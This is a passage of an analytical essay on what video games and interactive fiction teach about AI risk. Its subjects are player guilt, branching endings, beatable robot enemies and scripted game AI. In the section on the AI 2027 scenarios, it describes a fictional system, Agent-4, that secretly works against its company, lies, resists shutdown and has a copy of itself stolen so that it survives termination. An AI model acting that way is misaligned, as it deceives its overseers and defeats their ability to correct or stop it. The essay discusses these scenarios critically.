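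Jørgensen's evidence comes from five Norwegian players, all of whom admired *Spec Ops* and had played it some time earlier. Other players and critics found the game unconvincing. The interviews also make the contrast with film less clear. Mary, also 25, said that most games cut away after the player pushes the button, whereas *Spec Ops* keeps the camera on the result and "force feeds" players the fact that they did it. The scene is personal because the player acted, but its horror depends on lingering on the dead, which is a film-maker's technique.

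### Experiments on guilt

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this kind of guilt in 2014. They randomly assigned 185 people to play a shooting game as a terrorist, play it as a United Nations soldier, recall something they felt guilty about, or recall something that caused no guilt. They then answered three questions about guilt and thirty about their moral values. Playing the terrorist caused more guilt than playing the soldier. People who felt guiltier also gave more weight to fairness and to avoiding harm, the values that the terrorist violated.

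The first result is stronger because Grizzard and colleagues assigned the roles at random. They couldn't assign guilt itself, so people who already care about fairness and harm may simply have felt guiltier. Nobody watched a recording of the game, so the experiment can't show whether players feel guiltier than an audience would.

Later work supports the basic finding. Ahn, Grizzard and Lee (2021), in *How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?*, write that research has consistently found that immoral acts in games can cause guilt. But in a 2017 experiment by Grizzard and other colleagues, repeated play reduced guilt, and the reduction carried over to a new game. People played as a terrorist or a soldier four days in a row, then everyone played a different game as a terrorist on the fifth. *It's Double Edged*, an article on teenagers' moral reasoning, describes another study in which people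 who knew a game better felt less guilt and enjoyed it more. Players who master a game about a dangerous machine may therefore be the least troubled by it.

Players can also find excuses. *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt* lists several, such as treating the violence as justified, playing down one's own part in it and blaming the victims. Ahn and colleagues randomly gave players a moral or an immoral character. Those with the immoral one thought worse of their character, and players who thought worse of their character were less inclined to see its actions as their own. An obviously wicked AI may therefore give players someone else to blame, which is a reason for designers to make it seem reasonable.

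### Could the player have done otherwise?

Players cannot continue *Spec Ops* without carrying out the phosphorus attack, so they can fairly say that the designers caused the civilians' deaths and then blamed the player.

The philosopher Christopher Bartel examines this kind of case. Bartel (2016), in *Free will and moral responsibility in video games*, describes a bank robbery in *Grand Theft Auto IV* that players can't finish without shooting police officers. Bartel tried to sneak out without firing, died, and eventually gave in. Bartel then imagines Joe, who makes exactly the same moves but is delighted to shoot the police. Neither could have done otherwise. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible even for an act they couldn't avoid if it is what they want to do. On this view Joe is responsible for the shootings and Bartel isn't. (Bartel leaves open whether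 shooting imaginary police is wrong at all.)

Ted fits neither description, because he willingly attacked soldiers and enjoyed it, but didn't know about the civilians and was horrified to find them. By Frankfurt's test, he is responsible for the attack he thought he was making. The scene encourages him to accept more blame than that.

Bartel sets aside the option to stop playing, since a player who stops performs no further acts to judge. Defenders of *Spec Ops* think that option is the point. Anyone who wants to see how the story ends has to keep playing, and Jørgensen argues that doing so makes players complicit. A critic at The Society Pages, a sociology site, had never met a book or film that "seemed to blame me for continuing to read or watch", but Michael Haneke's film *Funny Games* (1997) does this. A killer talks to the audience about what it wants to see, and when a victim shoots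 the killer's partner, he rewinds the film and prevents the shooting.

The defence that players can quit applies only to what they do once they know the consequences. The designers of *Spec Ops* hid the presence of civilians, so players could not have known to quit to spare them. Players who continue after finding the bodies do so knowingly, but quitting at that point saves nobody. In *Train*, players who stop after the first card keep the remaining pawns off the trains, so stopping makes a difference and continuing is harder to excuse. In *R U Still in 2 It*, Smith (2023) thinks the argument about quitting harms *Spec Ops*, because players who treat the game as being about games miss everything else it is about.

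### From guilty players to dangerous machines

*Train* shows how ordinary goal-seeking can cause harm. The students filled boxcars to win a race, and they did not need to hate anyone to do it. A player who has delivered pawns to Dachau by accident has some reason to doubt that a machine must be malicious to be dangerous.

The player's guilt is a poorer guide to how an AI would behave, because it comes from values that the game's goal left out. A machine that earned points only for delivering pawns would keep delivering them after reading the word "Dachau". Players who remember their own shock might expect an AI to have a similar realization and stop, but it may have understood the consequences from the start.

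*Spec Ops* and *Undertale* also put one person in control, which could suggest that an AI disaster would depend on one person's decision. A company that builds an AI system divides the work among many people, most of whom never make a choice as clear as firing a missile. The people around *Train* are a better comparison, including the player who guesses the truth and says nothing and the spectators who don't want to interrupt. An employee who suspects a flaw in a model but doesn't want to delay its launch is more like them than like Captain Walker.

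## Choosing an ending

Players of *Spec Ops* can't avoid the phosphorus attack, but several games about intelligent machines end by letting players choose a future, such as destroying the machines or merging with them. In April 2025 a group of forecasters similarly let readers pick between two endings to a serious prediction about AI. Such a choice can help people see that the future depends on what they do, but it can also mislead them about what the decision would be like.

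### How a story branches

The simplest branching story would split at every choice and never rejoin. Ten yes-or-no choices would then need 1,024 endings, far more than a studio could afford to make. Designers instead track earlier choices with *state variables*, which are values the software stores. One variable might record whether a character is alive, and another might count how often the player has told the truth. Later scenes check these values, and some options become available only once a variable reaches a set value, called a *threshold*.

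Suppose each of the ten choices adds either one point or nothing to a single count, and seven points earn the good ending. The 1,024 possible histories produce only eleven totals and two endings, and 176 of the histories lead to the good ending. The count doesn't record which choices earned the points, which can have odd results. *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (Formosa, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of *Fallout 3*, where players can seemingly "make up for mass murder by piling water bottles on beggars".

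A game can check many variables at once. *Human–Machine Communication in Fantasy Realms* (Süngü, 2026) describes how a single line of dialogue in *Baldur's Gate 3* can lead to different results depending on dice rolls, the character's skills and companions, and the player's earlier decisions. The characters seem to adapt to the player, but human writers scripted all the branches in advance.

In some games, the player's choices throughout the story shape the ending. In *Detroit: Become Human* (2018), androids rebel against their owners. Whether a peaceful protest succeeds depends partly on public opinion, which the android leader's earlier actions have raised or lowered. In *Deus Ex* (2000), by contrast, players choose an ending in the last level, largely regardless of what they did before. They can merge the hero with an AI that wants to govern the world, destroy the global communications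 network, or hand power to a secret society.

*Mass Effect 3* (2012) combines the two structures. The Reapers, a race of machines, are wiping out the galaxy's advanced civilizations, and the player spends most of the game gathering forces against them. At the end, the AI that controls the Reapers explains that the player can destroy all synthetic life, take control of the Reapers, or merge synthetic and organic life. The size of the player's forces determines which options are available.

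Many players hated this. Psychology of Games' *Why Did the Mass Effect 3 Ending Ruin the Whole Series?* (2015) quotes the writer Paul Tassi's complaint that players made dozens of important choices across three games, but the developers then forced them into a final one. UT Austin's *Assuming Direct Control* adds that the three endings differed only slightly. Fans had probably hoped for scenes showing how their earlier choices had affected the galaxy.

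Some scholars also prefer endings that result from many choices. In *Beyond Choices*, which First Person Scholar reviews, Miguel Sicart argues that a stream of choices suits ethical play better than a single dilemma, because players can't easily trace a consequence to one decision. *Dan Staines and Malcolm Ryan on Moral Choice in Games*, a 2011 blog post, summarizes the pair's similar argument that players should express a moral choice through extended play. An AI company that skips one safety test and then another is closer to this structure than to *Deus Ex*, because if its system later did harm, nobody could point to the moment when someone chose that outcome.

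### What players choose

Games can record players' choices, and studios sometimes publish the totals. In November 2021, BioWare released figures for the remastered edition of its *Mass Effect* trilogy (Push Square, 2021). According to Gamepressure, 45% of players destroyed all synthetic life, 30% merged it with organic life, 17% took control of the Reapers and 8% refused all three options.

The 45% is a poor measure of how many players opposed intelligent machines. Earlier in *Mass Effect 3*, the player has to settle a war between the Geth, a race of machines, and the Quarians, who made them. AIPT reports that 80% of players brokered peace, which is possible only if enough of their earlier choices favoured it. Another 11% sided with the Geth and 9% with the Quarians. If these percentages and those for the ending cover the same players, at least a quarter of them made peace with the Geth and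 later destroyed them. Some may have had a selfish reason, since destroying the Reapers is the only ending that hints at the hero's survival.

The figures suggest that most players like to be good. Kotaku reports that 96% of players cured a disease condemning an entire species, and that the share who sabotaged the cure was twice as high in BioWare's 2013 figures. *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (Lange, 2014), a survey of more than a thousand gamers, found the same preference, although people were more likely to choose evil on a second playthrough. The remastered edition presumably attracted many returning players, so the fall in sabotage is a little surprising.

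Weaver and Lewis (2012), in *Mirrored morality*, gave 75 people a questionnaire about their moral values, then recorded them playing the first act of *Fallout 3*. Most players behaved morally and treated the game's characters much as they would treat real people, and their questionnaire answers predicted differences in their decisions. Antisocial behaviour made players feel guiltier but had no effect on their enjoyment.

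These players may have been responding to the characters or to the scoring. Many games display a *morality meter*, which adds up good and evil acts, and *Do You Feel Like a Hero Yet?* (2023) argues that moral choices mostly serve to unlock different parts of a game. It mentions that *Fallout 3* lets players disarm a nuclear bomb in the middle of a town or set it off, but offers nothing in between. Sicart distinguishes *reactive* players, who treat a game as a system to optimize, from *reflective* players, who think about what their choices mean.

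Formosa, Ryan and their colleagues built a game, *The Great Fire*, to test how a morality meter affects players' choices. Its main character is a cinema usher in 1940s Australia who faces a psychopath bent on revenge. Seven of the game's choices move the meter by 15 points towards good or evil. The researchers matched these labels to most people's intuitions for some players and reversed them for others, who earned 15 points of good for kicking a harmless dog. In a group of 89 players, those with the reversed meter made significantly fewer of the choices that most people find intuitive.

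The researchers also interviewed 25 players. In about 32% of the remarks they classified, players treated the meter as a score, in 21% they treated it as a moral guide, and in the rest they ignored or rejected it. One player with the reversed meter was considering stealing some money, saw that the theft would earn good points, and thought, "why not?" In *Good vs evil*, Thwaites (2023) writes that the team found most people ignored the meter when the right choice was clear and used it when the choice was ambiguous, and that about one in ten would do anything to win.

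Choices about advanced AI are much more ambiguous than the choice of whether to kick a dog. If these results carry over to them, a designer who colours one AI future green and another red could influence people's judgement where they are least sure of it.

### One ending or several

A film normally has one ending, so a director can make that ending seem inevitable. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes try to stop Skynet from starting a nuclear war. They reach a bunker where they expect to find the computer, but the bunker is an old fallout shelter, and the missiles launch while they are inside. Viewers see only the sequence of events the writers chose, and because nobody prevents the war in it, they may conclude that nobody could have.

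A novelist can more easily leave the outcome open, because a narrator can give several explanations without having to show any of them. At the end of *Golem XIV*, Lem's computer falls silent, and the people who knew it can only guess why. Films can be ambiguous too. A novelist can also print more than one ending, as John Fowles did in *The French Lieutenant's Woman* (1969).

The best argument for branching is that it shows how events could have gone differently. A player who fails to make peace with the Geth can replay the earlier missions, make other choices and succeed. *Detroit* makes outcomes easy to compare by displaying a flowchart after each chapter, with blank boxes for the branches the player missed. A film audience would have to imagine those branches. However, the designer wrote both the choice and its consequences, so the comparison shows what the designer thinks would happen.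 Experiments, such as a 2025 trial of a branching game about climate change, can test whether it changes what players believe.

### What a menu of futures implies

When a choice between AI futures appears as a menu, the format itself suggests several things, whether or not the designer believes them:

- The options are known. Players of *Mass Effect 3* don't have to wonder whether there is a better plan that nobody has thought of.
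- One person chooses. The hero decides for the whole galaxy, and nobody can appeal or refuse to cooperate.
- Each option does what its label says. In *Mass Effect 3*, the enemy's own AI describes the options, and it turns out to be telling the truth. In a real crisis, people would have good reason to distrust a machine's account of how to defeat it.
- The choice comes late. Players of *Deus Ex* can put off thinking about who should govern the world until the last level, whereas real people might by then have lost the power to decide.
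- No probabilities are needed. Suppose a player values controlling the Reapers at 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, and destroying them at a certain 70. Taking control is the better choice only if it has more than a 70% chance of working, but the menu gives no chance at all.

These simplifications do little harm in a space adventure. They matter more when somebody uses a menu to forecast real events.

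### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose most capable system, Agent-4, is secretly working against it. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks evidence of this to the press. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. Readers then reach the heading "Choose Your Ending" and pick "slowdown" or "race".

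In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers isolate copies of Agent-4 from one another, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. They then build systems whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control. The race ending leads to human extinction. *AI 2027 as Sci Fi* interprets it as a story built on two old themes, hubris and the treacherous adviser.

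*AI 2027* avoids some of the problems of a menu. A committee makes the decision, and two members could have reversed it by changing their votes. The choice also comes after more than two years of smaller decisions, including a recent one to let Agent-4 handle the company's cybersecurity. The slowdown ending leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power over the AI systems or uses it to end democracy.

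The team wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular result. It then wrote the slowdown ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, and revised it several times. A reader who sees two buttons side by side could easily assume that the endings are equally likely, but Max Harms, the author of *Crystal Society*, strongly disagrees. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the race ending the only realistic path and says that the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

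The AI Futures Project partly agrees. It concedes that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and depends on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles. This also weakens the comparison between the endings, because readers may attribute the whole difference to the committee's vote when much of it comes from what the writers assumed would happen after the vote.

Another objection is that offering a choice of endings works as advocacy. The text says at least three times that it is a forecast and not a recommendation, and its writers endorse few of the details of either ending, though they think slowing down is the better choice. Sergey, in *LessDoom*, predicts that most people will ignore these warnings, because one ending brings abundance and the other kills everyone. He also objects that there is no third ending, in which America slows down and a Chinese company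 wins. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain does lose its lead, but the American government restores its advantage by giving it other companies' computing power. Sergey is right that readers never see what happens if that fails.

The team clearly knew of other outcomes. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that its role-playing exercises, which start partway through the scenario, have had very different results, including a few world wars. The same page links to an alternative branch by David Abecassis and offers $2,500 for other good scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* offers more endings, with two for each of its five scenarios. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or several dominate, and each lists its assumptions.

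A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes two main changes to the original. OpenBrain has close American competitors, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 expects to be caught, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The American president orders OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4, and the company does, but this choice doesn't stop the system, which survives elsewhere and later spreads around the world. The scenario keeps the original dates to make the effects of the changes easier to see, though it also alters several smaller assumptions.

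Many readers had looked for a recommendation in the slowdown ending, and in July 2026 the team published one. *AI 2040* introduces its "Plan A" as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a deal between all the major powers for a slowdown that each side can verify.

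This time the team also gave probabilities. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the team thinks something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan happens. A reader of only the green ending of *AI 2027* would probably not guess that its writers consider even their preferred plan that dangerous.

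## Why AI opponents in games must be beatable

Kokotajlo estimates that even a careful plan could end in catastrophe about one time in seven. Few studios would sell a game in which someone could play well throughout and still lose to the machines. People who buy a game expect to finish it if they persist, so designers usually make robots that can kill the player a few times but can eventually be beaten.

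In Computing's *Video games, not killer robots, might hold the future of AI*, AI researcher Mike Cook says that an opponent that is too good beats the player all the time, and one that is too bad is no fun. A chess program at full strength would beat nearly all its customers. The Strong National Museum of Play's *To err is human, to forgive divine* explains that programmers therefore make the software sometimes choose a weaker move or blunder on purpose.

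In *how to play a game*, Lantz denies that Bowser, the monster Mario fights in *Super Mario Bros.*, is playing at all. Bowser looks like an opponent but is a set of rules in a game for one person. An optimizer in Bowser's place would search for a way to stop Mario, but here only the designer is searching for anything, and the designer wants a good fight.

### Fighting a Thunderjaw

In *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), by the Dutch studio Guerrilla, a hunter called Aloy fights animal-like robots with a bow. One of the biggest, the Thunderjaw, resembles a *Tyrannosaurus*. According to Game Developer's *Making Horizon Zero Dawn's Machines feel like living creatures* (2017), Guerrilla needed about 18 months to get from the first sketch to an enjoyable fight.

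In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, the player can start by scanning a robot for weak points. A critic writing in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Have You Played... Horizon Zero Dawn?* scanned a Thunderjaw and saw ten separate body parts light up, each with a different effect when hit. The critic shot off the robot's disc launcher, picked it up and fired it at the robot.

These weak points have an engineering rationale. Roboticists told Guerrilla that a skeleton works better on the outside, and the art director, Jan-Bart van Beek, saw that the tissue inside would make a "convenient soft spot for arrows". The studio also tried robots that were more like scorpions. PlayStation Blog's *The Making of Horizon Zero Dawn’s Machines* reports that the studio dropped them partly because players could barely hit their thin legs, though this would be an advantage in a real war machine.

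The robots also warn the player before they strike. In a PlayStation Blog post about the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West*, Guerrilla's designers explain that enemies usually take some time to show what they are about to do. Close attacks have a sound that builds until impact, and ranged weapons charge audibly. An enemy that half-notices Aloy walks over to investigate, which gives the player a grace period.

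Other studios weaken their enemies without telling players. Ken Levine, who created *BioShock* (2007), says in Game Developer's *tricks of the trade devs reveal how their games fool players* that the game's enemies are designed to miss their first shot. Kotaku reports that the series' Big Daddies, huge armoured guards with drills, move more slowly when the player is facing away, so that nobody dies without knowing where the attack came from.

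The machines in *Horizon* that nobody could beat belong to its past. Centuries before Aloy's birth, self-replicating military robots consumed the Earth's living matter, and an AI later restored life. Players learn this from recordings and documents, much as they would from a film or novel, while the robots they fight can be brought down with a bow.

### Why players want to fail

Designers sometimes let the machine win because players seem to like a game less if they never fail. Juul (2009), in *Fear of Failing?*, tested this on 85 people, mostly keen players, with a small game that combined *Pac-Man* and *Snake*. Players who lost some lives but finished the game rated it higher than both those who finished without losing any and those who never finished. The differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

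Juul found a clearer difference in how players explained their failures. People who said they had made a mistake liked the game significantly more than people who said it was too hard. Juul infers that players prefer to feel responsible for failing, though people who already disliked the game may have been more willing to blame it. The preference would explain the Thunderjaw's warnings, because a player who ignored the sound of a charging weapon knows what to do differently next time.

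In *The Art of Failure*, excerpted in Salon as *Video games make us all losers!* (2013), Juul writes that good games give people a fair chance, "whereas the regular world makes no such promises". A misaligned machine trying to win would have no reason to give people that chance by sounding a warning before it attacked.

### Drones in nineteen war games

The most detailed study of how the need for a fair fight affects fictional AI is about military shooting games. In *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?*, Franco and Qiao-Franco (2025) summarize this study, which they published in the journal *Security Dialogue*. They chose 19 popular games with at least one AI weapon, such as a drone or gun that selects and attacks targets by itself. They left out games with aliens or alternative histories, so the list includes *Call of Duty* and *Ghost Recon*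 but not *Halo*. For six months they watched recordings of people playing and read fan wikis, Reddit forums, developers' press releases and news stories.

Researchers found that games present the same weapons as "insurmountable enemies" in the story and "easy targets" in play. In *Ghost Recon: Breakpoint* (2019), a paramilitary group takes over a technology company and its drones. One of the game's producers wanted players to feel hunted whenever they saw a drone. The studio consulted a real manufacturer, Milrem Robotics, and one of the game's ground drones looks and moves much like a Milrem vehicle. But on Reddit, an experienced player assured a newcomer that the drones "can almost be too easy to destroy if you know how". In *Call of Duty: Black Ops II* (2012), the player protects the American president by shooting down scores of drones from a missile turret.

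*Breakpoint* also lets players decide how dangerous its drones are. On the "Arcade" setting, enemies take longer to notice the player and do less damage. On "Extreme", which the studio describes as realistic, they are highly accurate and lethal. Players on the forums chose whichever setting they enjoyed most. One preferred the second-easiest because it was no fun to have a drone spot them from 600 metres away and kill them with one shot.

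*Call of Duty: Black Ops III* (2015) contains a rare exception. At the end of the first mission, a robot tears off the main character's arms and breaks a leg while the player watches through the character's eyes. The player can't fight back because the scene is a short film with no controls. The designers had to stop the game to show a robot that nobody could beat. Many players in the recordings swore and laughed.

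Franco and Qiao-Franco attribute the contrast to money. A studio needs millions of customers, who want to feel powerful, whereas armies develop AI weapons partly so that people have less to do. AI weapons on the player's side also tend to be weak in matches against other people, who are customers too. A player of *Call of Duty: Infinite Warfare* (2016) compared one such drone to "wet paper".

Automatic guns in these games never hit a friend, and almost none of the games show civilian casualties. These omissions may be more misleading than the easy targets, since soldiers do shoot down real drones, and much of the danger comes from cheap ones arriving in large numbers. An enemy drone that kills the player is doing what its owners want, so it is much further from misalignment than a weapon that attacks the wrong people, which players hardly ever meet.

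Franco and Qiao-Franco also report that many players first learn from games how armies might use AI. This is plausible, but they don't say how many. They observed people who post videos and write on forums, who are probably keener and more skilled than most players, and skilled players find drones easier to destroy. They didn't question these people, so they could not compare anyone's beliefs before and after playing. They accept that players don't necessarily come away with distorted ideas, and argue only that such games make distorted ideas more likely.

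### Dying and trying again

A drone that kills on sight only delays a player who can try again. *In Search of Lost Time* (Juul, 2010) traces how most single-player games replaced a fixed number of lives with unlimited retries, so that players who fail now lose little except time. In *Flywrench*, the player dies every few seconds but loses only a second or two of progress. In *Pragmata* (2026), a game about an astronaut fighting robots on a moon base, death is temporary even within the story, because the astronaut collapses and then wakes up healed by his android companion (Gallagher, 2026).

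Retries greatly improve the odds of winning. Suppose a player has a 5% chance of beating a boss on the first attempt, and each defeat teaches them enough to raise their chance on the next attempt by five percentage points. They would have a 97% chance of winning within ten attempts, compared with 40% if they learned nothing from their defeats. Someone with only one attempt has a 5% chance, however much they could have learned from losing.

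If an AI killed everyone or took permanent control, people could not try again. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work against risks of this kind, because nobody would get the chance to learn from the error.

People still get some practice. Researchers learned something from the boat that circled in its lagoon, and they can study many small failures before a large one. People disagree about how much the small ones teach. A player who reloads a game meets the same boss in the same place. *Uncharted 2* changes how its enemies move on each retry so that players can't memorize the fight, but the enemies stay equally strong. Engineers who fix one AI system, however, go on to build a more capable one, which may fail in a way that the first could not. A boss also usually keeps no record of earlier fights, while the player remembers them, but a real AI might have read about earlier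 attempts to control machines like itself.

### Games that players cannot win

Some games always end in defeat. In *Missile Command* (1980), the player defends six cities against waves of missiles that keep getting harder to stop, and a good player can only delay the loss. Defeat doesn't necessarily put people off. Juul points out that most games of solitaire end in failure, yet people play again.

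Other games don't let players reload after dying. In *Spelunky* and *Brogue*, as Whitman Wire describes, a player who dies goes back to the beginning. They keep what they have learned, though, and can start again at once. Juul mentions someone who came closer to having a single attempt. He played the shooting game *Far Cry 2* and resolved to stop for good if his character died, but he made up this rule himself and the software didn't enforce it.

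In *Alien: Isolation* (2014), set on a space station, no weapon can kill the alien that stalks the player. Fire drives it off for a while, but mostly the player has to hide and listen. Unlike a boss fight, this teaches the player to avoid the enemy, since becoming a better shot doesn't help much. But a player who is caught restarts from their last save. The alien is also an animal that can be in only one place at a time, whereas a superintelligence that controlled the station's doors, cameras and air supply would leave the player nowhere to hide.

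Many people lose even to beatable machines. Chatfield observes in *Difficulty is the point* that most players never complete many video games. Those who give up may blame the game's design rather than conclude that their opponent was too strong. Juul got stuck in *Patapon*, where his warriors kept burning to death in a desert. He found online that plenty of others had the same problem, and put the game away, blaming its design. A player who gives up on an unbeatable AI could easily blame the design too.

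### Last-minute victories

Films share the bias towards human victory. WOPR learns that nuclear war is futile just before it can launch the missiles, and Sarah Connor crushes the terminator as it reaches for her. But a director can let the machines win without spoiling the film, as *Terminator 3* showed. The audience still sees the whole story, whereas players who can't beat a machine however well they play may feel cheated.

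Film heroes also tend to win at the first attempt, and viewers never have to find out whether they would have done the same. Juul makes a similar point about detective stories, whose readers can always believe they had worked out the answer. A game corrects this overconfidence, at least until the player wins. Someone who has died fifteen times fighting a Thunderjaw knows that their first plan was bad, whereas a viewer of *WarGames* never has to test a plan of their own.

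A film can also let a character retry. In *Edge of Tomorrow* (2014), a soldier fighting an alien invasion relives the same day whenever he dies, and improves as a player would. Near the end he loses this power and has to make the final assault with one life. The audience sees him fight both with and without retries, and can compare the two more easily than a player who can always reload.

### Does winning make people worry less?

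Juul measured how much people liked a game, and Franco and Qiao-Franco recorded what games contain and what players write about them. None of them measured worry, so it is a further inference that someone who has destroyed a thousand drones in games will be less afraid of a real one.

The players' comments give some reason to doubt it. People who discuss whether "Regular" is more fun than "Extreme" know that a studio chose how well its drones can aim. The same games might even increase worry. Franco and Qiao-Franco describe players realizing that AI could make future wars deadlier and that such wars might reach their own homes. A player could take that fear from the story and still enjoy shooting the drones.

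Researchers could use *Breakpoint*'s difficulty settings to test directly whether beatable opponents affect players' beliefs about real machines, since harder settings make the drones more dangerous without changing the story. They could assign people at random to "Arcade" or "Extreme", then ask them how a squad of soldiers would fare against real armed drones. If the "Arcade" players were more confident in the soldiers, beatable opponents would have affected their beliefs. Researchers could then ask about an AI that has no body to shoot at, to find out whether the confidence extends beyond drones.

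## Scripted characters and learned AI

Players of *Breakpoint* can choose how well its drones aim because programmers wrote the rules the drones follow. Most characters in games work this way, and developers have called the software behind them "AI" for decades. The same term now also covers chatbots and other systems whose behaviour comes from training. Someone who has mostly met AI in games might therefore expect a real machine to follow a script too.

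### How a guard decides what to do

The simplest common method is a *finite state machine*. The character is always in one state from a fixed list, and specific events move it to another. *Game AI Pro 360*, a guide for game programmers, gives the example of a guard in a castle.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | The guard hears a noise | Investigate |
| Investigate | A little time passes | Patrol |
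| Patrol or Investigate | The guard sees an enemy | Attack |
| Attack | The enemy dies | Patrol |
| Attack | The guard's health drops too low | Flee |

If a player throws a stone into the courtyard, the guard switches to Investigate and walks to where it landed. If the player stays hidden, the guard returns to his route. He responds to a second stone the same way, because nothing in the table depends on how many stones he has heard. If the player steps out, the guard attacks, and if the player wounds him badly, he runs. Unless a programmer adds a rule for leaving the Flee state, he will keep running for the rest of the game.

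The ghosts in *Pac-Man* (1980) have only three states, which Sturtevant's university lecture *Video Game AI* lists as chasing the player, scattering to separate areas and wandering while frightened. On the first level, the ghosts scatter for seven seconds and then chase for twenty, so a player who knows the timings can plan around them.

State machines become hard to manage as they grow. Four states allow 12 switches from one state to another, and fifty allow 2,450. *Halo 2* (2004), a science fiction shooting game, has about fifty behaviours, and its programmers arranged them in a *behaviour tree*, which groups related behaviours into branches. Isla (2005), in *GDC 2005 Proceeding*, explains that most branches are lists in order of priority. The software goes down the list and runs the first behaviour that is currently possible, then switches if a higher one becomes possible. The castle guard's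 list would be to flee if badly hurt, attack if an enemy is in sight, investigate if there is a noise, and otherwise patrol. A programmer could make him put out fires by adding one line in the right place.

The same lists can give characters a personality. The Grunts in *Halo 2* are cowardly because the programmers gave them unusually many reasons to retreat.

*Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) describes behaviour trees as a predominant approach in modern games, including those made with the development tools Unreal Engine 5 and Unity. However, as *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025) points out, the developer has to spell out every decision in advance.

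### Soldiers that plan

In the shooting game *F.E.A.R.* (2005), the software works out some of the characters' decisions during play. In *Three States and a Plan*, Orkin (2006) explains that each character has a set of goals and a set of actions. Each action has a numerical weight, conditions that must hold before the character can perform it, and effects. The software takes the most urgent goal and searches for the series of actions with the lowest total weight that would achieve it. Attacking achieves the goal of killing an enemy but requires a loaded gun, so a soldier with an empty gun reloads and then attacks.

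Programmers can steer the search by changing the cost assigned to each action. *EP 6.2* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008), part of a draft book about software and fiction, notes that an ordinary attack has a higher cost than moving to cover and attacking from there. Soldiers therefore use cover when they can reach it.

Orkin describes what happens when a player holds a door shut with their character's body:

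1. The soldier tries to open the door and fails. The software records that the door is blocked.
2. The software searches for a new plan, and the soldier kicks the door. This fails too.
3. The software searches again. The soldier dives through a window and lands close enough to hit the player.

Programmers wrote every action in this sequence, but the software chose their order. The soldier is a small optimizer because its software searches for the most efficient way to reach an objective. The castle guard has no objective and just follows rules about what to do next.

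Orkin also gave a rat the same two goals as the soldier, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The rat has no means of attacking, so the search finds no way to kill anyone and the rat just patrols. A player would probably take it for scenery. If a programmer gave it the soldier's actions and a gun, it would start shooting without any change to its goals. A film audience watching the rat would have no reason to suspect that it had a goal of killing, and someone watching a weak AI system could likewise miss a dangerous goal.

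The soldiers' planning works because their world is simple. Wardrip-Fruin cites research from the 1980s showing that this kind of search becomes impractical in a complicated or uncertain world. The soldiers also rarely need to plan far ahead, because an enemy's life expectancy is about twelve seconds, according to Orkin's slides.

### Looking clever

In the notes to *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a 2002 talk about the first *Halo* game, Butcher and Griesemer admit that they don't know how to make enemies intelligent, only how to make them appear so. One of their methods was to make the enemies harder to kill. They also reported what players thought of two versions.

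| Players' opinion of the enemies | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

Butcher and Griesemer don't say whether anything else differed between the versions. The studio usually brought in 25 to 35 people for a playtest, so the 8% may be only two or three of them. The players may not have been confusing strength with intelligence, since an enemy that survives longer has more time to do something clever, such as take cover, retreat or throw a grenade.

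Players also miss a lot of what characters do. In *Halo*, Grunts run away when their leader dies. At first nobody noticed, so the designers made every Grunt wave its arms and scream, and sometimes shout that the leader was dead. In a passage Sturtevant quotes, one designer still thought that fewer than a third of players had connected the Grunts' flight with their leader's death.

*F.E.A.R.* uses speech in the same way. The last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements, though Orkin's team never wrote a way for him to summon any. The player soon meets more enemies and assumes that they came in answer to the call. The software decides what the squad will do and then picks a suitable line, but one player wrote on a forum that the soldiers give each other orders and "actually DO what they're told!"

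### Three effects

Players can overestimate or underestimate a program. Wardrip-Fruin's *Three Play Effects* describes three ways a program's appearance can relate to its workings, and names each after an old piece of software.

*Eliza*, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a therapist, mostly by turning the user's last statement into a question. Many users assumed that it understood them. This tendency to overestimate a program's complexity is called the *Eliza effect*. It usually wears off once people have played with the program for a while. If someone tells such a program that they are a teapot, and it asks how long they have been a teapot, they begin to see that it is only rephrasing their words.

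James Meehan's *Tale-Spin* (1976) was a program that wrote stories about animals, and its reasoning was much more interesting than its prose. In one story, a hungry bear asks a bird where to find honey. The program works out what would happen if the bear believed various answers and finds that none would leave the bird better or worse off, so it has the bird lie because of its personality. None of this reasoning appears in the finished story. Literary critics mocked *Tale-Spin*, and Wardrip-Fruin uses the term *Tale-Spin effect* for cases where a program seems simpler than it is.

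The *SimCity effect* is the way play gradually gives people an accurate idea of how a program works. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.1*, quotes *SimCity*'s designer, Will Wright, as saying that players are trying to "reverse engineer the simulation". Wright accepts that their first idea of it may be wrong, as long as it gets them started. Eliza's users also start with a wrong idea, but when it fails they find only a text trick. *SimCity*'s players can correct theirs because the traffic and crime on the screen correspond to something in the program.

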